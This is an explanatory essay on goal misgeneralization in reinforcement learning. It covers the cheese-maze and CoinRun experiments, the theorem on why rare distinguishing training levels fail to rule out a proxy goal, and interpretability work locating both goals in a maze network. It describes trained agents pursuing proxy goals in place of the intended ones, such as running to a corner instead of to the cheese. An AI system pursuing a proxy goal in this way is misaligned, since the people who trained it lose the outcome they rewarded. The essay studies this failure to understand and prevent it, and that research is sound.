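# When rare disambiguating training episodes fail to stop an agent learning a proxy goal

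## Proxy goals and the training levels that expose them

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Many of the clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In one of the simplest, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in nearly all of its training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. After training, the mouse navigates new mazes well, but it still runs to the top left corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

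*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained a mouse to find cheese in mazes. In some training runs, the cheese was in the corner in all but about one maze in a hundred. In those rare mazes it was in a random place, so only going to the cheese earned a reward. The mouse still learned to go to the corner. This would not be very surprising if the cheese had always been in the corner, because going to the cheese and going to the corner would have earned the same reward. The puzzle is why training on the rare mazes did not correct this.

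### How the mouse learns

A level is one configuration of the environment. In the cheese mazes, a level specifies the walls on a 13-by-13 grid, the mouse's starting square and the cheese's square. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. The policy gives the probability of each move in each situation. A neural network computes these probabilities from an encoding of the whole maze, and training adjusts the network to increase the policy's reward.

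Reaching the cheese brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. For a policy π in a level θ under a reward function R, the expected return is

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step t. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so cheese at the end of a 20-step path is worth 0.999 to the power 19, or about 0.98, and cheese at the end of a 40-step path about 0.96. Dawdling costs the mouse very little and missing the cheese costs it nearly everything. Regret measures such losses: it is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the policy gets there. A mouse that sits in the corner while the cheese lies 20 steps from its starting square has a regret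 of 0.98.

Most experiments on this problem use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second learned function that estimates the remaining return from a given situation. Each update makes a move more probable if it turned out better than the critic's estimate and less probable if it turned out worse. PPO collects a batch of play and makes several small updates on it, using a clipped objective that removes the gain from pushing a move's probability far from its old value on a single batch. It then discards the batch and collects another.

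In the cheese experiments, each batch consisted of 128 steps in each of 256 mazes. The standard way to choose those mazes is domain randomization, which draws new levels at random from a fixed distribution. PPO then trains the agent to increase its average return over that distribution, so domain randomization is a form of expected-return training.

### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it, using a coin in a platform game and cheese in a maze. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To make "capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path: that it came from something pursuing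 a reward function, or from a device, which follows a fixed rule and has no goal. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and a path that the first explanation fits better. They tested this in a small grid and calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

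In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both incompetence and pursuit of the wrong goal in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is plain incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and accumulated penalties. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there, a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out. They use "goal" only to describe behaviour, so their definition doesn't require the network to contain a representation of the goal or a desire for it.

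The mouse passes the test for competence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their trained policies with a second reward function, never used in training, that rewards reaching the corner. Policies that did badly at finding displaced cheese did well on this measure and in ordinary mazes.

A badly written reward can produce behaviour that looks the same as misgeneralization. A mouse rewarded for touching the corner would also learn to run there. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how the mouse scores on its own training reward. The mouse rewarded for touching the corner would score highly, whereas a mouse that misgeneralizes scores poorly once the cheese has moved. In the cheese mazes, the reward was correct in every level, including the rare ones. Going to the cheese is therefore the intended goal, the one the designer wants and correctly rewards. Going to the corner is a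 proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour in most training levels but not in others.

### Levels that separate the goals

Some training levels can count against the proxy and others cannot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort them by looking at the policies that pursue the proxy perfectly. If all of these are also optimal for the intended goal, the level is non-distinguishing, and no amount of training in it will discourage the proxy. If at least one of them falls short, the level is distinguishing. With R for the intended reward and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy reward, a level θ is non-distinguishing when

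$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

and distinguishing when this inclusion fails. A stricter version comes with a constant C and counts a level as distinguishing only if some proxy-optimal policy loses more than C in return under the intended goal. For C above zero a few levels can fall between the two classes, because the proxy costs something in them but never more than C.

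A maze with the cheese in the top left corner is non-distinguishing. The shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so an agent that takes it gets the full return under either goal.

Consider a level where the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse in one direction and the corner is 15 steps away in another. The mouse gets the proxy reward only once, when it first reaches the corner. Under one proxy-optimal policy, it walks to the corner and stays there, for a true return of zero. Under another, it walks to the corner and then to the cheese, which it reaches about 50 steps after the start, for a true return of about 0.95 against a possible 0.98. The level counts as distinguishing because the first policy does so badly, but the second loses very little, so the paper's full name for such levels is "possibly proxy distinguishing".

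In a third maze, the cheese lies in the middle of the grid with a wall on each side of it. This maze doesn't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, even though the cheese is away from the corner, because no policy can reach the cheese. All policies earn zero and are therefore optimal for the intended goal, including running to the corner. Such mazes occur in training because the generating program places each wall independently with a probability of 25 percent and never checks for an open path. Around 7 percent of mazes are unsolvable from the generator that places the cheese at random, and around 18 percent from the one that always places it in the corner, since a corner is easier to wall off.

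The share of distinguishing levels, α, is the probability that a training level is distinguishing. In the experiments, α counts every maze from the random-placement generator, including unsolvable ones, so it slightly overstates the evidence the mouse receives. A nominal 1 percent is about 0.93 percent after excluding the unsolvable mazes.

The walled-in cheese also shows why the definition is one-sided. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a symmetrical definition, under which training is ambiguous between two goals if they have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. By that standard, the walled-in maze separates the goals, provided the mouse can get to the corner, because any behaviour is optimal for the cheese but only the shortest routes are optimal for the corner. But training on the cheese reward in that maze does nothing to discourage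 the mouse from running to the corner, so the one-sided definition is needed to tell whether training could correct a proxy.

### Why any positive share should be enough

If a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy's average return is (1 − α) times its average in the ordinary levels plus α times its average in the distinguishing ones. Going straight to the cheese is optimal in both, so learning to do it doesn't lower the mouse's return in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when a policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all levels.

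A corner-running policy earns the same return as a cheese-seeking one in ordinary levels. If disambiguating levels make up a fraction α of training, its overall average return is lower by α times its average regret in those levels. The two policies therefore tie when α is zero, but for any positive α, even one in a million, the corner-running policy is strictly worse, and an optimizer that found the true maximum would never select it.

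The rare mazes are also numerous in absolute terms. Training in the cheese mazes ran for 200 million steps, or about 6,100 batches of 256 mazes each, for a total of more than 1.5 million mazes. One percent of that is over 15,000 mazes in which the cheese had a random position. Rare levels can also be effective. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, a 2 percent share was enough to mostly correct the agent's behavior. Something about real training must therefore explain the cases where rare levels fail, and there are three main candidates.

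The learning signal may be too weak. At a share of 1 percent, a batch of 256 mazes contains two or three distinguishing ones, and at 0.1 percent about three batches in four contain none. The mouse may also learn little from each one. If it runs to the corner and waits, it earns nothing and the update makes that run less probable, but the update can't favour going to the cheese until the mouse has reached it by chance. Meanwhile, hundreds of ordinary mazes in the same batch reinforce the route to the corner. On this account, the rare levels do move the mouse towards the right goal, but training ends before they have moved it far enough.

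Alternatively, the proxy may be easier to learn, which is called proxy salience. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to prefer a proxy to the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or brings reward more often. A fixed corner is plausibly simpler for a network than cheese that might be anywhere. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape generally influenced their later choices more than colour did. They also found that when a second stage of training kept one feature of the old goal and changed the other, the agents came to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An early habit of going to the corner could similarly hinder learning about the cheese. Brown and Young's training mazes contained no rare exceptions, though,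 so their results don't show whether agents can keep following a salient feature despite contrary evidence.

The remaining candidate is tolerated loss, since real training ends at a policy that is only close to the best. The optimization threshold, ε, is the permitted shortfall in average return. If α is 1 percent, a policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average return, because the return in any maze is at most 1. That is within the threshold if ε is 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever α is no larger than ε, some policy within the threshold pursues the proxy in every level. The theorem doesn't show whether training will find such a policy. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give a reason it might in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, where they argue that training moves from simple policies with high regret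 to complex ones with low regret.

The three accounts lead to different expectations about what would help.

| | Train longer | Raise the share of distinguishing levels | Make the proxy less visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Steady improvement; ten times the training roughly makes up for a tenth of the share | Improvement in step with the number of distinguishing levels | Little change, as the rare levels are as rare as before |
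| Proxy salience | Little improvement once the proxy has taken hold | Improvement, but a more visible proxy needs a higher share | Marked improvement at the same share |
| Tolerated loss | Improvement only while average return still climbs towards its maximum | A jump once the proxy's average cost exceeds ε | No change in the proxy's cost, so none in what training tolerates |

Raising the share of disambiguating levels should help on every account, so it is the least informative of these tests unless one examines the shape of the curve. The same is true of regret-based training, which raises the share the agent meets by repeatedly choosing levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. Changing visibility separates the accounts better, and an experimenter can do it without changing the reward. In a second maze, where the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues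 varied how many copies of the dish's position the network receives as input.

If longer training improves results, this could support either the weak-signal or the tolerated-loss account, because longer training both adds distinguishing levels and shrinks ε. The accounts can also be true together. For instance, the threshold may determine which policies training can end at, while salience determines which of those it reaches.

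## Cheese near the corner of a maze, and coins moved in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues tried two ways of making a proxy unreliable during training. In a maze game, they varied the cheese's position within an area around its usual corner, which worked poorly until the area was large. In CoinRun, a platform game, they moved the coin to a random place in a small share of the levels. Doing this in only 2 percent of levels helped a great deal.

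The mazes used by Langosco and colleagues differ from the 13-by-13 ones in the later study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The usual corner for the cheese is the top right, the mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the largest mazes are 25 by 25 squares. The maze generator leaves exactly one route between any two open squares, so the mouse can always reach the cheese. The network's input is a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

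For each agent, Langosco and colleagues chose the size, between 1 and 16, of the top-right region where the cheese could appear during training. At size 1, the cheese was always in the corner. At size 5, it was in a random open square of the 5-by-5 block in that corner. In the test mazes, it could be anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions did better in these tests, but they still used location as a proxy "until the region is quite large", which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

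They put no number on "quite large" in their text, but Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied the same networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They found that the networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not go after cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 block, while those trained with sizes 3 to 15 sometimes did. In all thirteen of the latter, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese the farther it lay from the corner, even after accounting for how far out of its way the mouse had to go. Location therefore still mattered when the cheese had been placed throughout a region of size 15 in the upper right, which covers 225 of the 625 squares (36 percent) in the largest mazes.

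### Levels that expose one proxy but not another

A shortage of levels with the cheese off the corner can't explain this. The corner is one of 25 squares in a region of size 5, so, ignoring walls, the cheese is somewhere else in about 96 percent of levels.

A mouse that always runs to the corner still gets its reward in some of these levels, because the episode ends as soon as it touches the cheese, even on the way. In any maze larger than the region, its path crosses at least five of the region's squares, counting the corner itself. If we still ignore walls, the mouse would therefore miss cheese placed on at most 20 of the 25 squares. Walls lower that share further, but hardly to the 1 or 2 percent used in experiments with rare exceptions.

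All these levels still reward heading up and to the right. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so a mouse heading for the top right corner is also on its way to the cheese until the two routes fork. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics for the maze-network study, argues in a companion post that with a region of size 5, this fork was almost always inside the region too. The team had not formally checked the training mazes for exceptions.

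A mouse that follows the rule "head for the top right, and go to the cheese once it is close" earns almost the same return in the training mazes as one that goes straight to the cheese. In a test maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse following this rule passes the turning to the cheese and goes up to the top right corner.

The share of distinguishing levels, α, therefore depends on the proxy. In this training set, it could be as high as 80 percent for the proxy "go to the corner square", but it is close to zero for "go to the top right, then to any cheese nearby". This is because the formal definition of a distinguishing level compares the intended reward R with one proxy reward $\tilde{R}$, so the same level can be distinguishing for one proxy and not for another.

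This also suggests why larger regions helped. With a region of size 15, the route to the cheese can branch off long before the mouse gets near the corner. A mouse that misses the turning must come back for the cheese or go without it. Coming back reduces the reward only slightly, since Langosco and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.999, but going without the cheese means getting no reward. Large regions therefore contain more levels that penalize the looser rule than small regions, which contain hardly any.

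The maze experiment is therefore closer to the baseline cases, where training never separates the goals, than to a case where rare evidence fails to prevent a proxy goal. It gives some support to proxy salience, since the agents relied on location even though simply seeking cheese would have earned at least as much reward. But it doesn't show that a salient proxy can persist despite contrary evidence, because the training levels contained so little evidence against the one that persisted.

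### Both goals in one network

Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with a region of size 5. They ran it in 10,000 randomly chosen test mazes and kept only those where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. This meant dropping mazes where the cheese lay on the way to the corner or in the region used in training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time, even though this network is a standard example of goal misgeneralization. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reported 69.1 percent from another sample.

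Three distances predicted what it would do:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The greater any of these distances, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. A logistic regression (a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) using all three distances predicted the result correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9 percent. Removing either of the other two instead lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but those two are so closely correlated that the model can largely make up for losing one by using the other.

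Peli Grietzer reports a more direct test of the second distance. The team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. The evidence for the third distance is weaker, because the model's predictions were just as accurate without it in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

Discounting alone could explain why the length of the walk matters, but not why cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more than equally distant cheese elsewhere. Grietzer thinks the mouse goes for cheese more readily the more closely its situation resembles those in which it was rewarded during training, when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. The smallest mazes may have contributed to this. Some measured only 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 squares, so a region of size 5 would cover them completely,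 and the mouse would have practiced reaching cheese in every part of a maze, but only over short walks.

The network did detect the cheese. It has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers computed from the picture. Mini and colleagues found that in eleven of these channels, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it around the maze. They then replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from a different maze. The mouse's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

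They could also make the mouse less drawn to the cheese, or more drawn to the corner, without further training. For the cheese, they recorded how the network's internal values differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and subtracted this difference while the mouse was moving. This made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. For the corner, they compared a maze with a copy in which an open path led farther into the top right, and added the difference. This made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Making both changes at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse more likely to turn towards the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it less likely to go to the corner.

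The network thus contained both goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one the mouse followed. The team later corrected this description in its blog post as too simple, because the mouse sometimes ended up at neither the cheese nor the corner. The network's information about the cheese may also be less reliable outside the trained region. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up post, examined a channel whose values are high when the mouse needs to go up to reach the cheese. When the cheese was in the top right 5-by-5 block, very high values almost always meant that the mouse needed to go up, but they were less reliable when the cheese was elsewhere.

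These findings count against a simple version of the weak-signal account, in which the network has not yet learned to seek cheese at all, because it had learned to seek cheese in circumstances like those of training. More training on the same mazes would do little to teach it to go after distant cheese, and the blog post also rejects the idea that the agent had not trained for long enough.

### Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels

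CoinRun is a better test of rare evidence because Langosco and colleagues varied the share of levels in which the coin was moved. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Normally the coin is at the right end, next to a wall. An agent trained only on such levels generally runs past a coin placed in the middle and continues to the end.

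Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random reachable place. They then tested every agent in levels where the coin was always placed randomly. They report a great improvement with a share of 2 percent, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels. On the settings they list, training ran 256 games in parallel, so only about five would have had a randomly placed coin at any one time.

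Some failures must have remained when the coin was placed randomly in 2 percent of training levels, because they note that raising the share further made misgeneralization even less frequent. Shah and colleagues write that more diverse training prevents goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but in their version of the experiment the coin was away from the end of the level far more often.

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as misgeneralization only when the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. Agents that die or get stuck count as capability failures, which they measured separately in levels like those used in training. An agent that dies halfway through a test level therefore doesn't add to the misgeneralization rate, even if it was ignoring the coin.

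### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it on the way to the right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun* with a policy that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving diagonally down to the right. The policy collected a randomly placed coin in 55.5 percent of levels.

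They also trained an agent in the standard way, with the coin always at the right end, and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected 59.13 percent of them. Most of that success doesn't require seeking the coin, since the crude policy collected 55.5 percent. The trained agent improved on the crude policy by only 3.63 points, about a twelfth of the possible gain, and Armstrong and colleagues think even this plausibly came from its greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, they saw it jump up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

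The same correction applies to the paper's own remedy, a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Two of the five researchers list a company, Aligned AI, as their affiliation. The ACE agent collected 71.7 percent of the coins, 16.2 points more than the crude policy, or a little over a third of the possible gain. The subtitle's claim to be solving goal misgeneralization sounds more plausible with the raw success rate than with the corrected one.

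A crude policy is an imperfect baseline because it is worse than a trained agent at staying alive. Shah and colleagues instead reran their trained agent with the coin invisible, so its skill at running and jumping stayed the same. Its reward barely changed, which is good evidence that it had been collecting the coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often a policy that can't see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained without any random coins missed it less often than that baseline, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin. However, their baseline isn't comparable with the 55.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that the two sets of scores were very different, and one of the Langosco team confirmed that it had used a different baseline. A failure rate in CoinRun therefore has to be compared with the baseline from the same study.

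Because an agent that ignores the coin still collects some by accident, it loses little reward when only a few levels are altered. The standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues missed the coin in 41 percent of randomized levels. At that rate, if 2 percent of training levels are randomized, ignoring the coin lowers average return by at most about 0.8 percent of the maximum. PPO still corrected most of the behaviour with that few altered levels. This estimate is rough because it combines numbers from two studies, but it suggests that training in CoinRun doesn't generally stop at a loss of that size. If failures elsewhere happen because training leaves small losses uncorrected, then either training leaves larger losses uncorrected there or the losses are even smaller.

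The weak-signal account explains CoinRun more easily. An agent that always runs right touches the misplaced coin in more than half of the randomized levels and gets no reward in those where it runs past, so PPO has both successes and failures to learn from at once. A mouse that always runs to the corner may never reach cheese down a side branch, so PPO may have only failures to learn from. Randomizing 2 percent of levels may therefore provide more information in CoinRun than in a maze.

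### Coins in the last fifth of the level

In their CoinRun replication, Shah and colleagues placed the coin within a region, as was done with the cheese in the maze. The coin could appear anywhere in a stretch of each level that ended at the right edge, and they varied how far left the stretch began. This differs from adding rare exceptions to ordinary levels, because the same placement rule applied to every level. When the stretch covered only the last 20 percent of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

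The coin was moved often, but only a short way. Shah and colleagues moved it in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so a range of 20 percent allows three positions, at 80, 90 and 100 percent of the way along. If each is equally likely, the coin is away from the end in two levels out of three. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory, and nearly 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. They averaged the results over ten training runs. The benefit of moving the coin therefore isn't limited to PPO, but this experiment provides little evidence about how rare the moved coins can be and still help.

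The CoinRun result raises a problem for the account of the mazes given above. Coins in the last fifth of a level still reward running right, just as cheese in the top right block still rewards heading up and right. Yet the CoinRun agents learned to collect coins wherever the coins were, while the mouse did not learn to do the same with cheese.

The layouts of the two games may explain the different results, though neither group tested this. Suppose that both agents learn to head for the usual place and take the reward when it is near. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left edge, so running right will bring it close to the coin wherever the coin is placed. In a maze, the mouse can pass the turning to the cheese while the cheese is still far away. The same rule would then succeed in nearly every CoinRun test and fail in many mazes. If so, an agent that succeeds with randomly placed coins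 no longer ignores the coin, but it may still run right by habit.

A different kind of level would be needed to find out. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post about which goals agents tend to learn, similarly notes that "always travel to the right" fits the original training levels as well as "go to the end of the level" does. The two goals lead to different behavior only in levels where, for instance, the agent starts somewhere other than the left edge or the level ends somewhere other than the right.

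Langosco and colleagues built one such test for the agent trained with the coin always at the end. They let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. Ordinary CoinRun levels can't separate these two proxies, wherever the coin is, because the agent can't get past the wall.

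## Why near-maximal average return leaves room for the proxy

PPO mostly corrected a small average loss in CoinRun, but according to the tolerated-loss account, training in other environments can stop while such a loss remains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized this idea in a theorem that gives a condition under which a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere still counts as nearly optimal.

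### The theorem

The theorem compares training levels with deployment levels, which the agent faces after training. The share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β at deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

The theorem uses the stricter definition of a distinguishing level, in which some proxy-optimal policy must lose more than C. In the cheese mazes, C can be as high as 0.88. On a 13-by-13 grid, no shortest path to the cheese is longer than 128 steps, so the best return in a solvable maze is at least 0.999 to the power 127, or about 0.88. A mouse that goes to the corner and waits there gets no return when the cheese is elsewhere. If deployment uses the random-placement generator, β is about 0.92, because around 7 percent of its mazes are unsolvable and a few others have the cheese in the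 corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model the result of training as an arbitrary policy whose average return is within the optimization threshold, ε, of the maximum. With $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ for the distribution of training levels, the set of such policies is

$$\Pi_\varepsilon=\Big\{\pi:\;V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.01 is one hundredth of the largest possible return.

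By Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, $\Pi_\varepsilon$ contains a policy that is optimal for the proxy at deployment but whose average return there, under the intended goal, is more than βC below the best possible. In the cheese mazes, βC is about 0.81. With α and ε both at 0.01, a mouse could therefore be within 0.01 of the best average return in training but fall more than 0.8 short of the best at deployment.

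### The proof

The proof builds a bad policy, $\tilde\pi$, one level at a time. In each distinguishing level, $\tilde\pi$ copies a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C, which exists by the definition of a distinguishing level. In each non-distinguishing level, $\tilde\pi$ copies any proxy-optimal policy. A single policy can do this because the agent observes which level it is in. $\tilde\pi$ is optimal for the proxy in every level, and so also on average at deployment.

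The next step is to show that $\tilde\pi$ does well in training. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is optimal for the intended goal in every level, and let $V_D$ and $V_N$ be average returns in the distinguishing and non-distinguishing training levels. The training return of $\tilde\pi$ is

$$V(\tilde\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})=\alpha V_D(\tilde\pi)+(1-\alpha)V_N(\tilde\pi).$$

In a non-distinguishing level, every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the intended goal, so $V_N(\tilde\pi)$ equals $V_N(\pi^*)$. In the distinguishing levels, the proof assumes the worst, a return of zero. This gives

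$$V(\tilde\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\ge(1-\alpha)V_N(\pi^*)=V(\pi^*;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\alpha V_D(\pi^*)\ge V(\pi^*;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\alpha.$$

The middle equality holds because the training return of $\pi^*$ is the same kind of weighted sum, and the last step holds because no return exceeds 1. The shortfall is therefore at most α, which is within the threshold whenever α ≤ ε.

At deployment the weights are β and 1 − β. With primes for the deployment averages, since the distinguishing levels there may be different ones,

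$$V(\tilde\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})<\beta\big(V'_D(\pi^*)-C\big)+(1-\beta)V'_N(\pi^*)=V(\pi^*;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\beta C.$$

The two policies again tie in the non-distinguishing levels, and $\tilde\pi$ loses more than C in each distinguishing level. The result comes entirely from the change in the weight of the distinguishing levels, from α in the training average to β in the deployment average.

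### What the proxy costs on average

Suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing. In those levels, the best policy earns 0.9 and a policy that pursues the proxy earns 0.2. In the ordinary levels, both earn 0.95.

| | Ordinary levels (99%) | Distinguishing levels (1%) | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9495 |
| Proxy goal | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9425 |

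The proxy lowers average return in training by 0.007. If deployment consisted only of levels like those that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, the proxy would lower average return by 0.7.

A loss of 0.007 is also easy to mistake for harmless inefficiency. Each wasted step lowers the return by about 0.001, so a mouse that always goes to the cheese but wastes seven steps has about the same average return as the proxy-pursuing policy in the example.

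In this example, the proxy policy is within the threshold for any ε of at least 0.007. If ε is 0.008, the theorem's condition fails, because α is 0.01, but the proxy policy is still close enough to the maximum. The condition is a worst case that allows for a proxy policy earning nothing in levels where a return of 1 was possible. What matters for a particular policy is α times its average regret in the distinguishing levels. As long as the policy is optimal in ordinary levels, it is within the threshold exactly when

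$$\alpha\,\bar G_D\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar G_D$ is that average regret. A proxy that costs only 0.05 per distinguishing level could survive a share of 14 percent at an ε of 0.007. In the cheese mazes, the worst-case condition is nearly exact, because a mouse that always waits in the corner loses at least 0.88 in every solvable maze with the cheese elsewhere. Once such mazes make up more than about 1.14 times ε of training, that mouse is outside the threshold.

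By the same inequality, the average loss in distinguishing levels is at most ε divided by α for any policy within the threshold. If ε is 0.005, a policy can fail completely in distinguishing levels when they make up at most 0.5 percent of all levels. Its average loss there can be at most 0.5 when the share is 1 percent, and 0.05 when it is 10 percent. The limit tightens gradually as distinguishing levels become more common, which qualifies the sudden jump that the tolerated-loss account seemed to predict. A jump would follow only if training had to end at a policy that pursues the proxy in all distinguishing levels or in none. But the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

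If ε is zero, the set excludes any policy that loses reward in a distinguishing level, provided that level can occur in training. When Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese within five squares of the corner, no training maze had it at the bottom right, so even a perfectly optimized mouse could have ignored cheese there. The random-placement generator of Abdel Sadek and colleagues can put the cheese on any square, so no position is missing from training.

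### A permitted policy and a likely one

Theorem 1 does not show whether PPO will find a proxy-pursuing policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe only what is possible and do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others that do about equally well in training.

The proof also depends surprisingly little on the proxy. The training half only requires the bad policy to be optimal in ordinary levels and to have a return of at least zero elsewhere. Both conditions hold equally for a mouse that runs to the cheese when the cheese is in the corner and otherwise stands still, and for one that otherwise runs to the bottom right. Whenever α is no larger than ε, all of these policies are within the threshold, and so is going to the cheese in every maze.

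Yet the trained mice ran to the top left corner. A tolerated loss can explain why the rare mazes did not rule this out, but not why the mice learned it when the intended goal was available and earned slightly more. Explaining that requires some further preference, perhaps for salient proxies or for simple policies. Elliott and colleagues derive the preference for simple policies from the geometry of the regret function. "Run to the corner" is one rule for all mazes, whereas "run to the corner if the cheese is there, otherwise stand still" needs a condition, so a learner that favours simple rules would plausibly settle on running to the corner. But "go to the cheese" is also one rule for all mazes, and it is less obvious why the learner would not settle on that instead.

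The policy in the proof can also be stranger than any that training is likely to produce. If walls cut off the corner, no policy can earn the proxy reward, so every policy is optimal for the proxy. The policy in the proof can then avoid cheese within easy reach, even though going to the cheese would also be optimal for the proxy. The proof also counts any assignment of moves to situations as a policy, whether or not a neural network could represent it. This matters little for running to the corner, which the network clearly can represent, but it means that the theorem covers many policies we should not expect to see.

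"More than βC below the best" also measures lost usefulness rather than harm, since an agent can fall well short of the best and still do some good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects to theoretical results that compare an agent only with the best possible policy, including those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The paper proposes comparing the agent first with what would happen if nobody deployed one. By that standard, the mouse in the corner does no damage, because the cheese reward is never negative and a maze without a mouse also earns zero. A proxy goal could do damage in an environment where reward can fall below what it would be without an agent, but Theorem 1 doesn't address this.

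### Why the threshold is hard to measure

The threshold ε describes how close a policy's average return is to the maximum when training ends. PPO has no rule for accepting a policy once it comes within ε of the maximum, and in the cheese mazes, training ended after 200 million steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't report a value for ε in any of their experiments.

The tolerated-loss account is easy to state in a circular way. A mouse that always runs to the corner finishes at least $\alpha\bar G_D$ below the maximum. One can always pick an ε large enough to cover that shortfall and say that training tolerated the loss, but this only redescribes the failure. Explaining the failure requires an estimate of ε that is independent of the failed run.

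The most direct estimate is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one. In the cheese mazes, a computer can calculate the best return exactly. It is $\gamma^{d-1}$ if the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese has d steps, and zero if there is no path. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate this "oracle" return for one version of their regret-based training. One could also calculate it for mice trained with α at zero. Those mice lose no return by running to the corner in their training mazes, so any gap there comes from other imperfections in what they learned.

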